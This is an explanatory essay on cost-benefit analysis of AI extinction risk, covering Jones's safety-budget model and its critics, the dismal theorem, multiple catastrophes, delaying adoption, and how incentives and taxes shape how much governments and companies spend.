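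The expert probabilities are a more serious problem. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. Another is probability compression, the tendency to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1-in-1,000 chance might write down 1 per cent, because numbers much below that are hard to tell apart. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey reflects the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, wanted a careful risk analysis instead.

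Jones could reply that he allows for this by using a risk of 1 per cent, far below the survey's medians. He told Gilson that even a 1 per cent probability would justify economically large actions. But when ten years of costs are counted, optimal spending in his baseline is zero for a 1 per cent risk. He could defend a large budget by using higher estimates such as the survey's, but that would make Lashkari's criticism of the survey more damaging. Or he could keep the 1 per cent and argue that early spending is more effective than his curve assumes, but he has no measurement of that either.

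Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. Jones's main calculation treats them as equal, since it adds up what people would pay to protect themselves. If extinction is worse because it also ends all future generations, the best budget is higher, so Jones can present his figure as a lower limit in this respect. The best budget rises quickly in his version that includes one future generation.

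Some AI disasters might not kill anyone. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work. If safety spending also makes these less likely, Jones's calculation understates its benefits. But a funder would have to value those other benefits separately, because $10 million per person is the value of avoiding death.

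The model also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Lashkari asks what would happen if people were averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds. One way to represent this is to have them choose the budget that does best under the most pessimistic plausible view. This does not always favour more spending. Suppose one view is that there is a 5 per cent risk that money can reduce, and the other is that there is a 1 per cent risk that it can't. The first is more pessimistic, so people plan as though spending reduces the risk. If the second view is instead that there is a 5 per cent risk that money can't reduce, it becomes the more pessimistic one, and they spend nothing.

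The person in Jones's model also sets one budget for the whole period, whereas a government can revise its budget as it learns more. Lashkari, citing work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, proposes a model in which people decide how much AI to use and how much to spend on safety as they learn about the danger. Such a model could favour a smaller budget at first, partly for research into how dangerous AI is, and a much larger one later if the results are alarming.

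Lashkari's remaining objection is that safety spending and AI development may not be separate choices. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI. He puts all AI investment at about 1 per cent of American GDP, so Jones's baseline budget for safety is around 16 times the industry's investment. Research alone could probably not absorb that much.

Jones could answer that the budget need not consist only of research. Most of the 4 per cent of GDP in his Covid-19 comparison was lost output, not spending on masks or tests. The economic cost of developing AI more slowly could count in the same way, and his August 2025 slides list slowing down among the possible strategies. He also suggests taxing the chips used to train AI models, which would slow development, and spending the revenue on safety research. But his risk curve is for money spent on safety, so he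 would need a separate estimate of how much a delay lowers the risk.

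## The case for cost-benefit analysis of extinction risk and the objections to it

The optimal AI safety budget in Charles Jones's baseline falls from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero if we count ten years of costs instead of one. A critic could conclude that a method this sensitive to one assumption shouldn't guide decisions about human survival. But readers can find the problem only because Jones wrote down every step. A minister who announced that AI safety deserved 1 per cent of GDP would rely on assumptions about the same quantities without stating them, so nobody could check them.

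### What the method offers

Writing down the assumptions also shows which disagreements matter. For AI safety, the important disagreement is usually about the extent to which research lowers the risk, not about the value of a life.

A common unit also lets governments compare reducing extinction risk with other uses of public money. Finance ministries already compare road safety with vaccines and clean air. If officials leave extinction out because the numbers are too speculative, they in effect value preventing it at zero.

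Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued for cost-benefit analysis of extinction risk in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which covers asteroids, dangerous physics experiments and other possible causes of human extinction. When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, he suggests calculating the probability implied by government spending. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion. At that value, a government that turns down a $6 million-a-year programme that would remove one cause of extinction is acting as if the yearly probability of extinction from that cause were below 1 in 100 million. If scientists think the probability is higher, the government is spending too little.

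For AI, the calculation has to include how much the spending would reduce the risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding certain extinction is worth about $3,300 trillion to the United States. If its government refuses to spend another $100 million on AI safety research, it is acting as if the money would lower the risk by less than 1 in 33 million. Officials may have no idea whether that is true, but they can see what their refusal implies.

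Rough numbers can settle a decision when the benefits are far larger than the costs. Newberry estimates that asteroid surveys saved lives worth about 300 times their cost, so the surveys would pass a cost-benefit test even if he had overestimated the benefits a hundredfold. In Jones's baseline, with all ten years of costs counted, the first dollar buys only 42 cents of benefit. That spending fails the test, but it would pass if research were three times as effective as he assumes. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If three inputs are each ten times too high, the estimated benefit is a thousand times too high, and even the asteroid surveys would fail.

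### When nobody knows the probabilities

Economists distinguish risks with known odds from Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can specify the odds. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh uses house fires as an example of a known risk. The chance is about 1 in 300 a year, and insurers can price it from long records of past fires. No such record exists for extinction. Leigh still thinks abandoning cost-benefit analysis would deprive governments of a disciplined way to account for the scale of the loss.

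Expert opinion is a poor substitute for records. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists prominent researchers whose estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from zero (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 per cent. Prediction platforms reward forecasters for being right, but they cannot penalise a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

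Instead of averaging these opinions, a funder can ask how high a probability would have to be to change its decision. Suppose the United States is considering a $100 billion programme that would lower extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 if it worked and would otherwise achieve nothing. Success would be worth $3.3 trillion, so the programme is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 3 per cent. Judging whether the chance is above or below that threshold is easier than estimating it exactly. But this doesn't help much if informed people's estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent.

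Some economists would drop probabilities and judge each action by the most pessimistic plausible view, as in the worst-case rule Lashkari raises. For the $100 billion programme, the most pessimistic view is that it won't work.

| Decision | If the programme works | If it doesn't work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend $100 billion | Gain of $3.2 trillion | Loss of $100 billion |
| Spend nothing | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

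Under the worst-case rule, the right choice is to spend nothing. Minimax regret is a different rule, based on how much better the alternative to each decision could have been. Spending could be a $100 billion mistake, but not spending could be a $3.2 trillion mistake, so under this rule the right choice is to spend. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome can't choose, because extinction is possible under either decision.

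These rules therefore still require judgment. Under Lashkari's version, somebody has to decide which views are plausible enough to include, and one extreme view can determine the result.

Leigh argues that uncertainty should increase the weight given to prevention, because humanity can't learn from extinction and try again. This argument is persuasive when only the size of the danger is uncertain, but much less so when people don't know whether a measure helps, since flawed safety research could even raise the risk.

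### The dismal theorem

Even if people agreed on how to choose probabilities, the expected loss might be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman raised this possibility in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and his result became known as the dismal theorem. If the expected loss is infinite, the spending rule implies giving up almost everything to reduce the danger, and comparing costs with benefits becomes pointless.

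The theorem combines two ideas. The first is that limited data make extreme outcomes more likely than they seem. If an outcome follows a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance that it exceeds the average by five standard deviations is about 1 in 3.5 million. If people know the average but have to estimate the spread from only nine observations, they must allow for the spread being much larger than their estimate. The chance that the outcome exceeds the average by five times the estimated spread is then about 1 in 2,700. Economists say such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme.

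The other idea is that losses can grow faster than their probabilities fall. If a person's γ is 2, halving their consumption makes their last dollar four times as valuable. The table shows this person's losses if each further tenfold fall in consumption is a hundredth as likely as the one before, or half as likely. The losses are over one year, measured in years of today's consumption.

| Consumption falls to | Loss if it happens | Expected loss, each step a hundredth as likely | Expected loss, each step half as likely |
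| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth (1% chance) | 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A hundredth | 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| A thousandth | 999 | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| A ten-thousandth | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 12.5 |

In the third column, the expected losses add up to about 0.1 years of consumption, and the most extreme disasters add very little. In the last column, each row adds about five times as much as the one above, so the total grows without bound. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the spread can produce a tail fat enough to cause this. He kept his own results finite by setting a lower limit on consumption, which he linked to the value of human survival, but the results then depend heavily on that limit, and nobody knows what it should be.

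William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. Besides a fat tail, it requires that people regard the loss as limitless when consumption approaches zero. They would then give up nearly all their consumption to avoid a tiny chance of having none. But in practice, people accept a small chance of death for modest benefits, as when they cross roads or board aeroplanes.

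The value of a statistical life also limits the loss from extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, based on a value of $10 million per life. Losing a year of life is then a loss of at most 6 years of consumption, and with a γ of 2, living on a tenth of today's consumption would be worse than death. Capping every loss in the table at 6 gives an expected loss of 0.06 years of consumption in the third column and 0.12 in the last, so the fat tail doubles the expected loss instead of making it infinite.

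Nordhaus's reply therefore seems right for a calculation that counts only people now alive, since the total value of their lives is finite. Losses can still be unlimited if the calculation includes an endless succession of future generations without discounting. Weitzman's argument about data also still holds. The chance of the extreme outcome was about 1,300 times as high when the spread was estimated as when it was known, so a funder who fits a thin-tailed curve to a short record may badly underestimate the danger.

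### Several dangers at once

AI is one of several possible causes of extinction, and the best amount to spend on preventing each may depend on the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing all of several catastrophes may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one on its own would be.

Suppose a society faces two dangers that would each destroy much of its consumption without killing anyone. It would pay up to 50 per cent of its consumption every year to remove either danger, and removing either costs 40 per cent, so each programme passes a cost-benefit test by itself.

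If people would give up half their consumption to remove a danger, removing it is as good for them as doubling their consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's framework, when γ is 2, the gains from removing separate dangers add up, so removing one such danger is worth a 100 per cent increase in present consumption, and removing two is worth a 200 per cent increase, which triples it. But the costs multiply, because each programme leaves 60 per cent of whatever consumption there is, and both together leave 36 per cent.

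| Dangers removed | Effect before costs | Consumption left after costs | Overall effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Either one | 2 | 60% | 1.20 |
| Both | 3 | 36% | 1.08 |

Removing one danger is as good as a 20 per cent rise in consumption, but removing both is only as good as an 8 per cent rise, so the society should remove one and accept the other.

However, removing more than one danger is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose the other danger is smaller, so people would pay 20 per cent of their consumption to remove it, and removing it costs 10 per cent. Removing both dangers then raises the overall effect from 1.20 to about 1.22, so the second programme is worth adding. Martin and Pindyck's rule compares combinations of programmes because testing each one separately isn't enough to choose among them.

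This problem is serious only for very large programmes. If people would pay 1 per cent of consumption to remove each of two dangers, and each programme costs 0.9 per cent, removing both is nearly twice as good as removing one. A government considering $10 billion for AI safety and $30 billion for pandemics can assess them separately with little error, but one considering Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP for AI alone can't ignore what it would give up elsewhere.

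Extinction adds an effect in the other direction, because protection against one danger is worth more when people won't die of another. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 64 to 80 per cent, a gain of 16 percentage points. Removing the other as well raises it to 100 per cent, a gain of 20 points. If each danger has only a 1 per cent chance, the gains are 0.99 points and 1 point, so a funder can ignore the difference.

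### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Calculations of the best safety budget usually take the development of AI as given, but a society could also develop it more slowly or not at all. *The A.I. Dilemma* examines when using AI is worth the risk, leaving safety spending aside.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, each further year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1 per cent figure for illustration. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1 per cent chance of death is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should go ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption.

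How soon people stop using AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that they keep using it for 40 years. Their consumption rises 55-fold, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost is 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and they shouldn't use AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

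In Jones's richer version, the only risk of extinction comes at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Effect of AI if people survive | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
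| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is only slightly better than rapid growth because each further dollar adds so little to the welfare of people who are already rich. With γ at 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption. Rapid growth of 10 per cent raises that to about 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the future with AI is worth the same, on average, as the future without it. For rapid growth, that is 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or about 5 per cent.

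Longer lives matter far more than faster growth. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the value of the future with rapid growth to 458. Almost all of this comes from the extra years. Even without faster growth, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 per cent.

These results help explain why people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to build AI. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept only a small risk, unless γ is close to 1, while someone who expects it to cure most diseases can accept a much larger one. But the model assumes that people would not get these cures without AI. If ordinary medical research would eventually achieve some of the same improvement, the acceptable risk is lower.

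Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. In the case with infinite consumption and γ at 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI doesn't reduce deaths. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation also gains from longer lives.

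### When people would rather not build it

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a much more cautious conclusion. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that without it, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With it, growth speeds up and AI systems take over the important decisions, but the systems' goals may not include human survival.

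In their main case, γ is 2, the discount rate is 3 per cent and AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year. People would then build AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below about 1 in 100,000. If extinction were certain to come eventually, they would build it only if at least 379 years remained. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, they would never build it.

If γ is 1 and the other assumptions are unchanged, people would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45 per cent. They would also build AI that was certain to kill everyone after about 42 years, because they could enjoy enormous consumption first.

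The acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 comes largely from an extremely high value of life. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life stops being worth living. With γ at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At Jones's figure of $40,000 for yearly consumption, a year of life is worth nearly $2 billion. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates give an acceptable risk of about 8 per cent.

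The paper's case with γ at 1 implies that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption, which is much closer to what people pay for safety. So the choice between building AI and stopping it depends on a value that economists can at least partly observe, and the paper's most cautious result doesn't fit those observations.

Their estimates of willingness to pay also need careful interpretation. With γ at 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption in the safe world grows by 30 per cent a year, they would be consuming as much as they do today after about seven years. But a government that has to finance safety research before this boom has much less to spend.

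### The value of waiting

Jones notes that even if a society decides AI is worth the risk, it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, although his calculations don't include this option.

His numbers illustrate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2, AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year, and adopting it now has a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold rises to about 0.58 points, because some people will die before they can benefit. In either case, waiting a year would be a net loss if researchers learned nothing in that time.

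Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study delay in more detail, but they consider disasters from misuse, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, that damage the economy without killing everyone. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors can't switch back.

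In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in an earlier survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and then causes yearly damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology. Half of those sectors cannot stop using the technology.

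Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, that chance falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, every sector should be using it after about 40 years.

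If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should be adopted more slowly in this model because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so people lose relatively little by waiting. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

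The case for such a long delay depends on the model's assumption that people learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, so they can wait for information while giving up very little. If they can discover the dangers of AI only by using it widely, they learn less during a long delay. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might help people learn about safe uses, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

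In this model, half of the affected sectors return to the old technology after a disaster and the economy carries on, but extinction would leave no sectors to switch back. This strengthens the case for learning before adoption, but it also makes the absence of disasters less reassuring, since today's systems may be harmless only because they are too weak to kill everyone. Twenty safe years with one generation of AI would therefore be poor evidence about the safety of a much more capable successor.

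### Who decides and who pays

All of these models have a single planner, or one representative person, who bears the costs and receives the benefits. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, an informal post about Jones's paper, calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if".

Countries can together spend too little on reducing extinction risk if each counts only the benefits to its own citizens. Suppose the world consists of ten identical countries, research has logarithmic returns, and the best worldwide budget for AI safety is $100 billion. Each country gets a tenth of the benefit, so it wants total spending to stop at $10 billion. Once one country has spent that much, the others have no reason to add anything, and the world spends a tenth of the best budget even though every government did its own calculation correctly.

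Companies bear an even smaller share of the loss. Suppose an American AI company with 10,000 employees could lower extinction risk by one in a million by delaying a product for a month. At $10 million per life, the delay is worth $3.3 billion to Americans but only $100,000 to the employees. If the delay costs the company $500 million in sales, the company has little reason to wait. It has even less reason if a competitor would release a similar system that month, because its own delay might barely reduce the risk.

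In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes this as a distortion in what people invent. A company that makes AI more capable can sell the result, while many of the benefits of making it safer go to competitors and future generations. He thinks markets will therefore produce too much dangerous capability and too little defence. Some safety work is profitable, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell, but companies have the least incentive to do safety work that customers never notice.

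Rivalry between states has a similar effect. A government may believe that slower development would be safer for everyone but refuse to slow down because it fears another country will gain a military advantage. Growiec and Prettner add that the people who run the leading AI companies are probably less risk-averse than most people, given how they succeeded in business. The people choosing how much risk to take may therefore have a lower γ than the public that shares the danger.

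Taxes could make companies take more of the loss into account. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax on a sector equals the expected damage that its companies ignore. Suppose a disaster would cause yearly damage worth four times a sector's output, and companies would bear half of it. They ignore damage worth twice their output. At the start, the chance of a disaster in any year is 1 per cent (20 per cent times 5 per cent), and the chance of being unable to switch back is 50 per cent. If the discount rate is 4 per cent and the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the tax is

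1% × 50% × 2 ÷ (4% − 2.6%) = 71% of the sector's output.

After 20 years without a disaster, it falls to about 30 per cent. If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the initial tax is five times the sector's output, which amounts to a ban.

To set such a tax, a government would need to know how much damage each sector could cause. A single tax for all sectors would be simpler, but it can't correct the problem when the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until they are more confident that it is safe. Neither a tax nor a ban restrains companies in countries that don't adopt it.

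Governments also have political reasons to spend too little. Leigh points out that people can see the cost of prevention but not its benefit, so voters may conclude that a safety programme that stopped a disaster was unnecessary. An individual voter gains almost nothing by studying the subject, since one vote has so little influence, and people who haven't been born can't vote.

Governments and companies would bear only a small part of the loss from extinction, so a planner's best budget is a poor forecast of what they will spend. For the same reason, low spending is poor evidence that safety research isn't worthwhile.

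A government acting alone also needs a different calculation from the planner's. Suppose a pause in AI development would lower extinction risk by 1 percentage point if every major country joined, but by only 0.1 points if the United States paused alone, and would cost Americans $5 trillion either way. The joint pause would be worth $33 trillion to Americans, but the solitary one would be worth only $3.3 trillion, less than it would cost. The United States should then refuse to pause alone but be willing to pay a great deal for an agreement that other countries would keep.
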